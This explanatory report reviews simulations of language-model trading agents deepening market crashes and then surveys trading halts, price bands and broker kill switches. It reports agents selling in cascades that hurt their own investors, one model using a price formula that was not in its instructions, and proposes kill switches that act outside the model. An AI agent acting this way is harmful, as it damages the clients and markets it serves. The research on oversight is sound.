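To study this change, Saxena and colleagues put single agents running other models into markets with five copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which forms bubbles. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash both started by forecasting fair value, earned little and switched to extrapolating the trend. GPT-5 Mini did so cautiously, and the bubbles grew more slowly than in a market of Qwen agents alone. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict what the other agents would forecast. It earned about two thirds more than GPT-5 Mini, and the bubbles grew and collapsed faster.

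Using several models is therefore an unreliable safeguard if some of them adapt to the rest. But these results come from only one mixture of six models, and the rules reward agents for predicting the price even when it is absurd. Real investors can profit by selling an overpriced asset and waiting for the price to fall, although it may take longer to fall than they can wait. Several of the stronger models also recognized the original experiment from their training data, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes used the price formula, which was not in its instructions.

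The finding that models do little copying seems the most likely to become outdated, since stronger models now exist than any in these studies. Hansen and Lee's models, the newest from early 2025, avoided herding largely because they overlooked the information in other traders' actions. Gemini-3-Flash, a later model, tracked the other agents closely and earned more by doing so.

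## Simulated crashes with hundreds of language-model agents

Two papers from autumn 2026 simulate a crash, because tests in calm markets can't show what language-model agents do when prices are already falling, and researchers can't start a crash in a real market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) puts hundreds of agents into an hour of trading in one stock. Kohli models thousands of client portfolios that trade 20 stocks daily for years. Agents make some shocks much deeper in both simulations, but the results differ on whether a wider mix of AI models would help.

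### From a model's answers to an agent's orders

Wang and Saxena first measured how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. They wrote 108 market situations and gave each one to every model three times. In each situation, the model held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil and could buy, sell or hold. The price had moved between −6% and +6% in the past five minutes, and the position was either new or showing a 3% loss. Half the situations included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

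All three models usually sold everything after the report. In the simulated market, a false headline alone caused a crash once enough agents received it. Without a headline, the models behaved very differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sold in up to a third of cases if the position was losing money.

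Each simulated agent sells with a probability taken from these measured answers. If DeepSeek sold in eight of nine answers to a given situation, an agent based on DeepSeek sells with a probability of 89% in that situation. The researchers interpolated the probabilities for situations between those they tested. When an agent sells, it sells its whole position in one order.

Each agent decides once every 240 seconds. Wang and Saxena took this figure from TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several language-model roles debate each trade. TradingAgents typically needed at least that long to reach a decision in its fastest configuration. The agents start their cycles at different times, so about 100 out of 400 decide in any minute.

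### One share and the traders who know its value

The simulated share is always worth $100. Its price changes every second according to a simple rule:

Price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random change

Here λ is the market impact of one share. It is $0.0004 in a calm market and rises up to fivefold when the price has been volatile over the past minute, which imitates the loss of liquidity in May 2010.

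Value traders pull the price back toward $100. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that level, and sell at the same rate when it is above. At $98 they buy 160 shares a second, which raises the price by about six cents in that second. If nobody else trades, they halve the gap in about 21 seconds.

Besides the false headline, Wang and Saxena tested two shocks that involve no attacker. In the smaller one, someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and the price falls 2.6%. In the larger one, which resembles the big futures sale of May 2010, someone sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, and the price falls 9.2% and recovers within minutes.

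The value traders' rule largely determines both falls. The larger program sells about 733 shares a second. The value traders buy that many only when the price is 733 / 80 = $9.17 below value, so the price drops about that far and stays there until the selling ends. The share's value never changes, so any further drop the agents cause is amplification.

### One model deepens the crash and another does not

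Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times and averaged the deepest fall. The table shows the results for 400 agents.

| Model behind the 400 agents | Smaller shock: deepest fall | Larger shock: deepest fall |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Luna | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemini | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek | 6.7% | 17.3% |

As the price falls, the DeepSeek agents' positions go into loss, and many of the agents sell when their turn comes. Their sales lower the price for the agents that have yet to decide. In one run of the larger shock, the price was down to about $91 when most of the agents' sales arrived, near the end of the program. Those sales pushed it to about $82. Luna's agents don't react to prices, so they don't add to the fall.

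The 400 agents together own 120,000 shares. If they all sold over one 240-second cycle, they would add 500 shares a second to the selling, enough to lower the price by another $6.25. Thinning liquidity deepens the crash further. When the researchers kept λ constant, the agents deepened the crash by 4.2 percentage points instead of 8.1.

The investors who owned the agents fared worst. DeepSeek agents sold 66% of their investors' shares at prices at least 5% below value, and those investors ended the hour 6.9% worse off than if they had kept their shares.

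Each situation had only nine answers, so Wang and Saxena also redrew those answers at random to see how much the results depended on chance. The 17.3% figure changed little, with most redraws giving 15.8% to 18.1%. Results for the smaller shock varied much more. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the share of runs in which the price fell at least 5% ranged from 40% to 100%.

The researchers also tested the method by having Luna make about 10,000 live decisions in the simulated market, and crashes were as frequent as with the stored answers. But that test used the false headline, so it doesn't cover DeepSeek's tendency to sell after price falls, on which the 17.3% depends.

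### What makes the fall deeper or shallower

Wang and Saxena then changed one assumption at a time, always with DeepSeek agents and the larger shock.

| Setting | Deepest fall without agents | Deepest fall with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Decisions every 120 seconds | 9.2% | 24.6% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Half as much buying by value traders | 18.4% | 31.6% |
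| Twice as much buying by value traders | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Cycles of 60 to 600 seconds, different for each agent | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Each sale split into two orders | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 9.2% | 12.8% |

Faster agents are more dangerous in the simulation because they can sell while the price is still dropping. An agent on a 60-second cycle decides five times during the five-minute selling program, while one on a 240-second cycle decides once or twice. A firm that buys a faster model to protect its clients from a crash may make the crash worse if other firms do the same.

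A deeper market makes both the crash and the agents' addition to it smaller in dollars, but the agents still nearly double the fall when value traders buy twice as much. Depth matters more for the smaller shock, where 400 agents increased the fall from 1.3% to only 2.2% with twice as much buying.

Giving each agent its own decision cycle spreads out the selling. The agents make about as many decisions per minute as before, but the quick ones make most of them, and they can't keep selling once their positions are gone. More than half of the agents have a cycle longer than the selling program, so some don't decide until the program is over. Splitting orders also spreads out the selling, because part of each sale reaches the market after the worst moment.

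The mixture of models had a result of 12.8%, close to the 12.4% average of the three single-model results, so the fact that it was well below 17.3% is little evidence that diversity helped. A market in which every agent ran on Luna would have done better than the mixture. In this test, a model's own reaction to falling prices mattered more than whether other agents used the same model.

Giving agents different instructions also had mixed effects. Wang and Saxena assigned five personalities, such as a cautious retiree, a value investor and a momentum trader. This reduced the fall with DeepSeek agents to 14.1%, but raised it from 9.2% to 12.7% with Luna agents, because those told to act as momentum traders began selling when prices fell. Making agents less alike can therefore introduce shock-amplifying traders into a group that had none.

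### Stopping an agent or selling its shares

Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for language-model traders and found that none included a way to halt trading without going through the language model. Seven had released code, and none of that code enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. They then added such controls to the simulated agents.

The order freeze blocks all new agent orders for ten minutes if the price falls within 60 seconds by more than three times the typical one-minute move in a calm market. That threshold is a drop of roughly 0.2%, based on the simulation's figures. The hard limit prevents an agent from holding more than 300 shares and stops it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Both work like kill switches because they take effect without a decision by the model.

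| Control, with 400 DeepSeek agents | Smaller shock: deepest fall | Larger shock: deepest fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limit | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Both | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Modeled exchange pause | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Together, the freeze and the limit removed all of the amplification. They did so without making the agents more varied or slower.

An ordinary stop-loss had the opposite effect. It also acts when an agent has lost 3%, but it sells the shares instead of stopping the agent. Across all three models and three shocks, 400 of 450 runs ended with the price down by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents over the threshold, and their sales triggered more, as in 1987. Every simulated agent had the same threshold. The order freeze didn't help, because stop-loss orders in the simulation bypass it.

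Halting is a safe choice here partly because the price always returns to $100. Wang and Saxena therefore tested a case where true news permanently lowers the share's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents sold so heavily that the price fell roughly another 10% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. With both controls, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. But none of these investors had borrowed money, and a fund that has can't always wait.

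The freeze also interrupts trading when there is no shock. In a typical hour without one, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the Gemini agents' own trades moved the price enough to trigger it. Real share prices make many sudden small moves that the simulation's random changes don't include, so a limit this tight would probably be triggered more often in practice.

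The exchange pause had much less effect. Wang and Saxena modeled the rule that American exchanges apply to large stocks. Under this rule, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the past five minutes, and if it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. In 300 runs with a false headline, the rule never paused trading after the headline.

A slow enough crash does not trigger the rule because the average falls too. If the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average at the end is $96.80. The price is then just under 5% below the average, so trading continues. The larger shock was sudden enough to start two pauses in a typical run, but the agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

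### Thousands of portfolios on a few models

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a language model's output determines whether an agent sells. In Kohli's, an AI agent manages each client's savings, but risk rules attached to the agents trigger most of the large sales. Kohli's agents are simple programs, and he set how similar their opinions are to match measurements from real language models.

The model has three channels through which agents can act alike:

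- **Shared data.** All agents estimate risk from the same price history with the same formula, so their estimates jump on the same day.
- **Shared models.** Agents that run on one company's model tend to favor the same shares, and agents on different companies' models partly agree too.
- **Synchronized automation.** The agents check their risk rules continuously and act on them at once, and clients consult their agents more often when markets are moving.

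Half of the agents have a volatility target, which cuts their holdings when risk estimates rise. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves the client's holdings after they fall 15% from their peak.

Kohli calculates how closely the agents' opinions agree from three numbers:

r = (1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H]

Here h is the part of each opinion that is specific to the client, set at 0.4. c is the correlation between different companies' models, set at 0.48 based on Ross and colleagues' experiment. H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same company's model. Kohli estimated H at 0.66 from the use of consumer chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the market.

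The average correlation is then 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49. For a very large group, the effective number of traders is 1/r, or about 2.0. The table applies the formula to other market structures.

| Market for AI models | H | Correlation of opinions | Effective number of traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Consumer chatbot shares | 0.66 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Shares of business spending on models | 0.28 | 0.38 | 2.7 |
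| Ten equal providers | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.1 |

Even if millions of clients were split equally among ten providers, they would be only about as varied as three independent investors, because different models already agree so much. This result depends heavily on the value of c, which Ross and colleagues estimated from only seven models.

For prices, Kohli started from the daily returns of 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. The simulation joins random 20-day blocks of these returns into new histories and adds the effect of the agents' trades:

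Price effect = daily volatility × √(agents' net orders / daily trading volume)

If volatility is 1.2% a day, net sales worth 4% of a day's volume lower the price by 0.24%, and sales four times as large lower it by 0.48%. The effect fades over the following weeks.

The main outcome is the tail loss, defined as the five-day fall in the 20-share index that the agents' own trading causes or exceeds only 1% of the time. The tail loss was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5%, and 2.16% when they held 15%. But the index's annual volatility over ten simulated years hardly differed, at 19.5% without agents and 19.7% with agents holding 15% of the market, so a regulator watching volatility would probably miss the agents' effect.

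Speed also mattered in this simulation. Kohli compared the agents with older automated advisers that have the same opinions and risk rules but review each client once a month, on different days. The agents' tail loss was about 1.5 to 1.9 times the advisers', but this estimate is imprecise. When agents held 5% of the market, the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79.

### Crowded shares without market-wide selling

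Kohli found that a more concentrated market for AI models did not produce larger falls in the index, despite the small number of effective traders. The tail loss was about the same whether every client used one provider or opinions were completely independent, and if anything it was slightly smaller with one provider.

This is mainly because an opinion about which shares are best moves money from some shares to others. If a popular model prefers Microsoft to Exxon, a million clients may sell Exxon and buy Microsoft on the same day. Both prices move, but the total amount invested in shares stays the same. For the index to fall, agents have to sell shares in general, and in the simulation they do that mainly because of the risk rules.

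When agents held stronger opinions, the extreme five-day moves they caused in single shares grew from 3.90% to 4.85%, while their effect on the whole index barely changed. Kohli concludes that shared models lead to crowding in individual securities. The evidence that more providers would reduce this crowding is weak. Switching to ten equal providers changed the extreme single-share moves by 1% to 3%, well within the margin of error. Tailoring advice more closely to each client reduced agent-driven moves of one share relative to another by 10% to 15%.

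The tail loss is slightly smaller with one provider because, under the square-root rule for prices, crowded bets reduce the effect of general selling on the average price. Suppose the risk rules sell one unit of each of two shares, and the price effect in percent is the square root of net orders. If agents have made no other trades, both shares fall 1%. If agents have already bought four units of one share and sold four of the other, the first is up 2% and the second is down 2%. The same selling then leaves them up 1.73% and down 2.24%, so the average falls only 0.25%.

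When Kohli changed the rule to make the price effect proportional to the orders, the apparent benefit of concentration shrank until it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The more reliable finding is that concentration didn't increase the tail loss under either rule.

Concentration clearly made the fall in the index larger when one provider's model failed. Kohli gave the agents of a single provider a falsely pessimistic view for five days. This lowered the index by up to 1.05% when the provider served 80% of clients, compared with 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the same error reached every provider's model, the index fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, however many providers there were.

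### Varying and staging the risk rules

Kohli then tested ways to reduce the tail loss, with agents holding 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on the tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% (±5) |
| Advice tailored much more to each client | +6% (±3) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Different settings for each client's risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| Limit on the agents' combined daily trading | −35% (±4) |
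| Spread trades, varied rules and trading limit together | −63% (±4) |

Varying the rules means giving clients different volatility targets, loss thresholds and lookback periods for estimating risk. The trading limit caps the agents' combined orders at 10% of market volume whenever they exceed 20%. It took effect on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two changes, because those had already spread out most of the selling.

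The best remedy depends on the rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut the tail loss by 65%, while spreading trades over five days cut it by only 19%. Slower trading doesn't stop the agents from all responding to the same volatility signal. When every agent had a drawdown rule, spreading trades helped more, cutting the tail loss by 34%. Varying the thresholds had no clear effect, probably because clients with different mixes of investments already reach a 15% loss on different days.

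The combined package reduced the tail loss by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions, including price effects proportional to orders. It had no measurable cost to the average client. Some clients could still be worse off, because a person whose losses have reached the agreed limit stays exposed for longer if the agent takes five days to sell.

Adding random noise to each agent's opinions to make the agents differ did not help. At the highest level tested, the noise multiplied trading by about eleven, cost clients more than 2% a year and raised the tail loss by 12%.

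### A fragility index and a replay of 2020

Regulators don't know clients' portfolios or risk settings, so Kohli also proposed a warning measure that needs only market prices, an estimate of market impact and the agents' total net orders:

Fragility index = 10,000 × Y × volatility × √s / (1 − k)

Y is the strength of market impact, s is the typical daily swing in the agents' total net orders as a fraction of market volume, and k is the feedback strength, as in the multiplier for portfolio insurance. To estimate k, a regulator would multiply how strongly agents react to yesterday's price change by how strongly their orders move today's price.

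Kohli created 240 simulated markets with random settings, calculated the index from the first half of each market's history and used it to predict the tail loss in the second half. In markets set aside for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in tail loss, compared with 23% for the agents' share of the market and none for the concentration of model providers.

These results are limited evidence for the index, because it contains the same square-root rule that sets prices in the simulation, and a real market may follow another rule. Leaving k out of the formula made no difference to the predictions, so the index mostly measures how much the agents' combined orders swing. Feedback is weak in Kohli's markets. Even when price effects were proportional to orders and every agent had a risk rule, k reached only about 0.06, which makes a fall about a sixteenth larger. Kohli's agents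 do damage mainly through a single round of selling together, whereas sales by Wang and Saxena's DeepSeek agents lead other agents to sell.

Kohli also replayed seven historical declines with agents added. The agents had the largest effect in the crash of early 2020. The index of 20 companies historically fell 39.7%, and agents holding 10% of the market made the fall 8.6 percentage points deeper. With the combined package, they deepened it by 2.5 points, give or take 2.6. In the long declines of 2008 and 2022, the agents didn't push the bottom any lower. They sold early and had begun to buy again before prices reached it.

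The replay assumes that 2020 prices reflected only news. But funds with volatility targets and other forced sellers were active that spring, so those prices already include some of the selling that the simulation adds. The 8.6-point figure may therefore be too high.

### Where model diversity would matter

The two simulations differ in what triggers a sale. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the language model's output determines when agents sell, so replacing DeepSeek with Luna in two thirds or even one third of the accounts would make a crash shallower. Kohli's agents sell in a crash because of a volatility target or a loss limit. These rules work the same way with any company's model, so changing the model has no effect.

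Real systems often combine a learned model with hand-written limits. To judge whether model diversity would help, regulators would first have to find out which part causes the large sell orders during a crash.

Although one simulation runs for an hour and the other for years, agents in both do less damage when they act at different times or sell in several steps.

### Assumed prices and missing people

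The simulations use different price rules. Selling twice as many shares in a given second moves the price twice as much in Wang and Saxena's market, and about 1.4 times as much in Kohli's. The best evidence on ordinary trading supports Kohli's rule. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, analyzed every account that traded on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over nearly eight years. They estimated how the price effect grows with the size of a large order in 2,299 samples of heavily traded shares. The average exponent was 0.489, where 0.5 means the effect grows with the square root of order size and 1 means it grows in proportion to order size.

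But Sato and Kanazawa measured individual traders' orders, which traders usually split into many pieces, whereas Kohli applies the rule to the combined orders of all clients. For small orders, Sato and Kanazawa expect the effect to be proportional to order size, so Kohli's rule probably exaggerates the damage from a little general selling in an otherwise balanced market. Average behavior over eight years is also weak evidence about a fire sale, for which Caccioli and colleagues assumed a steeper rule.

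The proportional rule probably contributes to the worst outcomes in Wang and Saxena's market. If all 400 agents hit their stop-loss within the same second, they sell 120,000 shares, and a $100 price falls by $48 even at the calm value of λ. Wang and Saxena tried a smaller and a larger λ but kept the rule proportional. Their stop-loss result is good evidence about the direction of the effect but weaker evidence about its size.

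Neither simulation includes much human behavior. The value traders always know what the share is worth, never run out of money and never stop buying, unlike the market makers of May 2010. On the other hand, no new buyers arrive when the price is 17% too low, and nobody at a brokerage switches the agents off. Kohli represents all other investors only through the price formula, and acknowledges that professional traders who foresaw the agents' sales might reduce their effect by buying or worsen it by selling first, as some traders did in 1987.

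Kohli worked alone, Wang and Saxena worked together, and other researchers have had only weeks to check the results. Kohli has released the code and raw results, which should make checking easier. The models will also change. TradingAgents, the source of the 240-second cycle, now defaults to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and Wang and Saxena didn't measure how that model reacts to a falling price.

Nobody has compared either simulation with the behavior of real agents. Ren and colleagues found that existing studies cover how agents interact inside one firm's system or a simulated market, but none records coordination between firms in a live market. Kohli's smallest scenario gives agents 1% of the American stock market. That is hundreds of billions of dollars, more than a thousand times the money in Robinhood's agent accounts.

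Wang and Saxena's scenario is closer to present conditions because it concerns one thinly traded share. Its 400 agents hold $12 million of stock. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents are enough to cause a crash after a false headline, and Wang and Saxena calculate that this would be about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But each simulated agent holds $30,000, while the average real account has about $1,700. To match the 400 agents, about 7,000 real accounts would have to put all their money into the same small company, and by default each owner would also have to approve the sale.

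## Trading halts, price bands and kill switches in use

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, controls attached to the agents prevented most of the damage, while a pause by the exchange only softened the worst crash. Real markets use both kinds of control. Exchanges halt all trading after a large market-wide fall and keep each share's price within a band. Brokers and trading firms limit their own orders and can cancel them with a kill switch. Halts have a mixed record, partly because traders know the rules and may sell before a halt prevents them from selling.

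### Halting the whole market

American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt can start at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. The Securities and Exchange Commission made these rules permanent in March 2022. Its order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), traces how the thresholds changed.

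The first US rules for market-wide trading halts, from 1988, set the triggers at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which were then 12% and 19%. By July 1996 share prices had risen, and the same falls were only 4.5% and 7%. The exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but on October 27, 1997, a fall of about 4.5% still triggered the first halt. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 the Dow had reached the second limit, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges then switched to percentages, starting at 10%. The Flash Crash of May 2010 was a fall of about 9%, too small to trigger a halt, so in 2012 the SEC approved the current thresholds.

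### Price bands on single shares

The Flash Crash also led to Limit Up-Limit Down, the American rule behind the exchange pause in Wang and Saxena's simulation. It keeps a share's price within a band around a reference price, the average of trades over the past five minutes. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the width of the band on each side of it:

| Previous closing price | Large companies' shares and heavily traded funds | Most other shares and funds |
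|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

For a large company's share with a reference price of $25, the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If the best offer to sell drops to $23.75 and nobody accepts it or cancels it within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for at least five minutes. The bands double in width for the last 25 minutes of the day for large companies' shares and for the cheapest shares.

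In 2025, prices reached a band this way 97,195 times, and 10,763 pauses followed, about 43 a day. Roughly 65% of the pauses were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more. Shares in the thousand or so large companies together averaged less than one pause every two days.

These bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Several American exchanges were due to begin trading overnight on December 6, 2026, and regulators approved a looser rule for those hours. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), most shares can trade between 20% below the lower of two evening reference prices and 20% above the higher one. Reaching the band doesn't automatically pause trading, but the share's main exchange can decide to halt it, which closes the share for the rest of the overnight session.

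Prices may move more at night because so few people trade. Overnight trading made up 0.8% of all trading between April and June, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Software agents that run strategies while their owners sleep could therefore be trading when order books are thinnest and price bands are loosest.

European exchanges set their own limits, and Europe has no common market-wide halt. In April 2025 ESMA proposed standards that would normally require each exchange to have two kinds of circuit breaker. A static one measures price changes from a fixed reference, such as the price in the last auction, and a dynamic one uses a reference that moves with recent trades. Exchanges would have to consider how volatile and liquid each type of security is, and review their method at least once a year.

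### Limits inside brokers and trading firms

A control inside a firm can stop one faulty program while everyone else keeps trading. The US SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker generally has to control these checks itself, so a customer can't turn them off to gain speed. The rule doesn't specifically require a kill switch, but many exchanges offer one.

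The European standard for algorithmic trading firms, RTS 6, requires each firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders at every trading venue. The firm must also limit the price, value and number of its orders, and its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. A firm has the same duties whether a learned system or hand-written rules set its orders.

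The case of Knight Capital, an American market maker, shows why automatic limits matter. On August 1, 2012, its faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight had position limits but had not connected them to anything that would stop the orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million the next year, in its first case under the Market Access Rule.

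A kill switch that cancels orders removes a firm's bids but doesn't reverse its completed trades or reduce its debts. If many market makers use their kill switches in the same minute, the order book can empty as it did in May 2010.

### How a halt could bring buyers back

The economists Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein argued in 1991 that heavy selling can keep buyers away because they don't know what price they will get. An investor who thinks a share is worth $95 may see it trading at $90 but hesitate, because the price on the screen could be out of date and the order might go through at $98. During a halt, the exchange can collect orders, publish a likely reopening price and then match buyers and sellers at a single price. The halt also gives slower investors, such as pension funds, time to find out why the price fell.

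*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes price spirals in shares as coordination failures, like bank runs, in which people sell because others are selling. A halt might interrupt such a spiral, but the prospect of a halt also gives people a new reason to sell quickly, since anyone who waits too long may be unable to sell.

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam developed this objection in 1994. Suppose a fund has to raise cash by the end of the day and would normally sell at 3 p.m. If it fears a halt before then, it may sell at 1 p.m., when fewer buyers are in the market. The early sale moves the price more, which makes a halt more likely.

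### Why prices can fall faster near the threshold

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) showed that a halt can cause early selling even if nobody has to raise cash. Its model has two groups of investors who disagree about what shares are worth.

Suppose the optimists value a share at $100 and the pessimists value it at $92. The optimists have three quarters of the wealth and have borrowed from the pessimists to buy extra shares. Without a halt, the price in the model is the wealth-weighted average of the two valuations, 0.75 × $100 + 0.25 × $92 = $98. Now suppose the exchange closes for the day if the price falls to $90.

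1. While the market is open, the optimists can manage their debt by selling some shares whenever bad news arrives.
2. Once the market closes, they can't sell. More bad news could leave them owing more than they own, so they want to repay their loans before the halt.
3. To repay them, they have to sell shares to the pessimists.
4. The pessimists will hold those shares only at a price they consider fair. When the halt begins, the price therefore equals the pessimists' valuation, however little of the money they have.

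Suppose bad news then lowers both valuations by $2, to $98 and $90. Without the halt rule, the price would drop from $98 to $96. With the rule, the pessimists' valuation has reached the threshold, and the market closes at $90. A $2 change in value has become a fall of almost $8. (It is slightly less because the mere possibility of a halt would have kept the first price a little below $98.)

In the full model, the optimists sell gradually as a halt becomes more likely, so the price becomes more volatile as it nears the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect, and it is surprisingly strong when there are few pessimists. If the optimists had 95% of the money, the ordinary price would start at $99.60, and the fall to $90 would be larger.

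The rule also helps in the model by making very large price ranges within a day less common, which could save some investors from forced sales. However, the model's halt lasts until the end of the trading period, so the optimists have more to fear from it than from a 15-minute pause.

The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) added evidence from market data. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the researchers used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 to measure how trading changed with the market's distance from the nearest threshold. As the market approached a halt, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises. Volatility rose most steeply close to the threshold.

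These patterns match the model, but they don't by themselves show that the halt rule caused them. The market only comes near a 7% fall when the news is very bad, and bad news makes prices volatile even without a halt rule. Days like that are also rare, so much of the evidence closest to the threshold comes from a few weeks in 2020.

### China, January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after extreme price swings the year before. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day.

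The index reached both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day under the new rule. After the first halt ended, it fell to the second threshold in seven minutes. It reached both thresholds again on January 7, and the whole trading day lasted 30 minutes. China's securities regulator suspended the rule that day.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to news, and contributed to volatility and speculation.

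The thresholds were probably part of the problem. Chinese share prices were so volatile that a 5% fall was not rare. When trading resumed, investors knew that a further fall of about two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. The American market had behaved similarly in October 1997, when the two limits were less than three percentage points apart.

But the halt rule can't explain the whole decline. Investors had other reasons to sell, including weak economic data and a falling currency, and the index kept dropping for much of January after the rule was gone. The rapid falls between the two thresholds are better evidence that the rule sped up selling than that it made investors value Chinese shares less.

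### March 2020

The American thresholds of 2012 went unused until the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020. Each fall triggered a 15-minute halt. The halt on March 16 began one second after the market opened.

The index fell further after every halt. Its lowest points were 8.0%, 9.6%, 12.2% and 9.8% below the previous day's close, so it never reached the 13% threshold. The American thresholds are six percentage points apart, compared with two in China, so the index could fall further after the first halt before triggering a second one.

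A working group of exchanges and industry advisers studied the four halts and concluded that they had calmed the market. It saw no magnet effect, because prices had settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds. It also noted that the index had fallen 6.07% on March 11 without reaching 7%.

That is weak evidence against the early selling that Chen and colleagues describe, because it is hard to tell from where prices settle after a halt whether fear of the halt made them fall faster beforehand. Three of the halts also came so soon after the opening that there was almost no earlier trading to examine.

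The SEC accepted that the halts had worked mechanically and had done no apparent harm. All S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the SEC judged the evidence on volatility inconclusive, because prices usually become less volatile as the morning goes on, so a halt at 9:35 a.m. might not be the cause of the calmer trading that followed. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, saw no obvious signs of market dysfunction as prices approached the thresholds and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

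In 2016 an advisory committee suggested raising the first threshold to 10%, partly because of China's experience, but the SEC kept it at 7%. The working group had found that the index fell at least 7% on only 16 days since 1962. Exchanges must now report on any halt within six months and test the system regularly. The futures market widened its overnight price limit from 5% to 7% to match the first threshold for shares.

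### August 24, 2015

Halts in single securities can cause a different problem, because the price of one security often depends on the prices of others. Arbitrageurs normally keep the price of an exchange-traded fund close to the value of the shares it holds. If many of those shares aren't trading, arbitrageurs can't tell exactly what the fund is worth or hedge by selling the shares, so they bid less for the fund or don't bid.

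This happened on the morning of August 24, 2015, as share prices around the world fell on fears about China's economy. Nearly half of the shares the funds held opened late at the New York Stock Exchange, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Many funds' prices plunged, and trading was halted 1,278 times that day. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, although about 80% of such products had none. Even funds whose shares had all opened on schedule were very volatile, so late openings can't have been the only cause.

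The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) examined 462 funds. Ninety had at least one halt, 50 had more than four, and one had 11. Heavily traded funds rarely halted.

The clearest evidence of mispricing comes from three funds that track the S&P 500. SPY and VOO stayed fairly close to the price of E-mini futures, while IVV moved far from it and was halted twice. Between the halts, IVV's bid-ask spread grew to more than 250 times its usual size. The funds held nearly the same shares, so IVV's price can't have reflected a difference in value.

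It is harder to say how much of this the halts caused. Funds with more halts had wider bid-ask spreads, but a thin order book also makes a halt more likely. Cornerstone described its work as exploratory and did not try to separate the two effects. A halt probably did more harm when it stopped trading in something arbitrageurs needed to price or hedge a fund than when it stopped trading in a fund whose price was already absurd.

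The SEC's study found that opening procedures and trading rules had worsened the volatility, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Exchanges then changed how they set the day's first price band. If a share opens without a trade, the band now starts from the previous day's close. It could previously start from the midpoint of a very wide opening quote.

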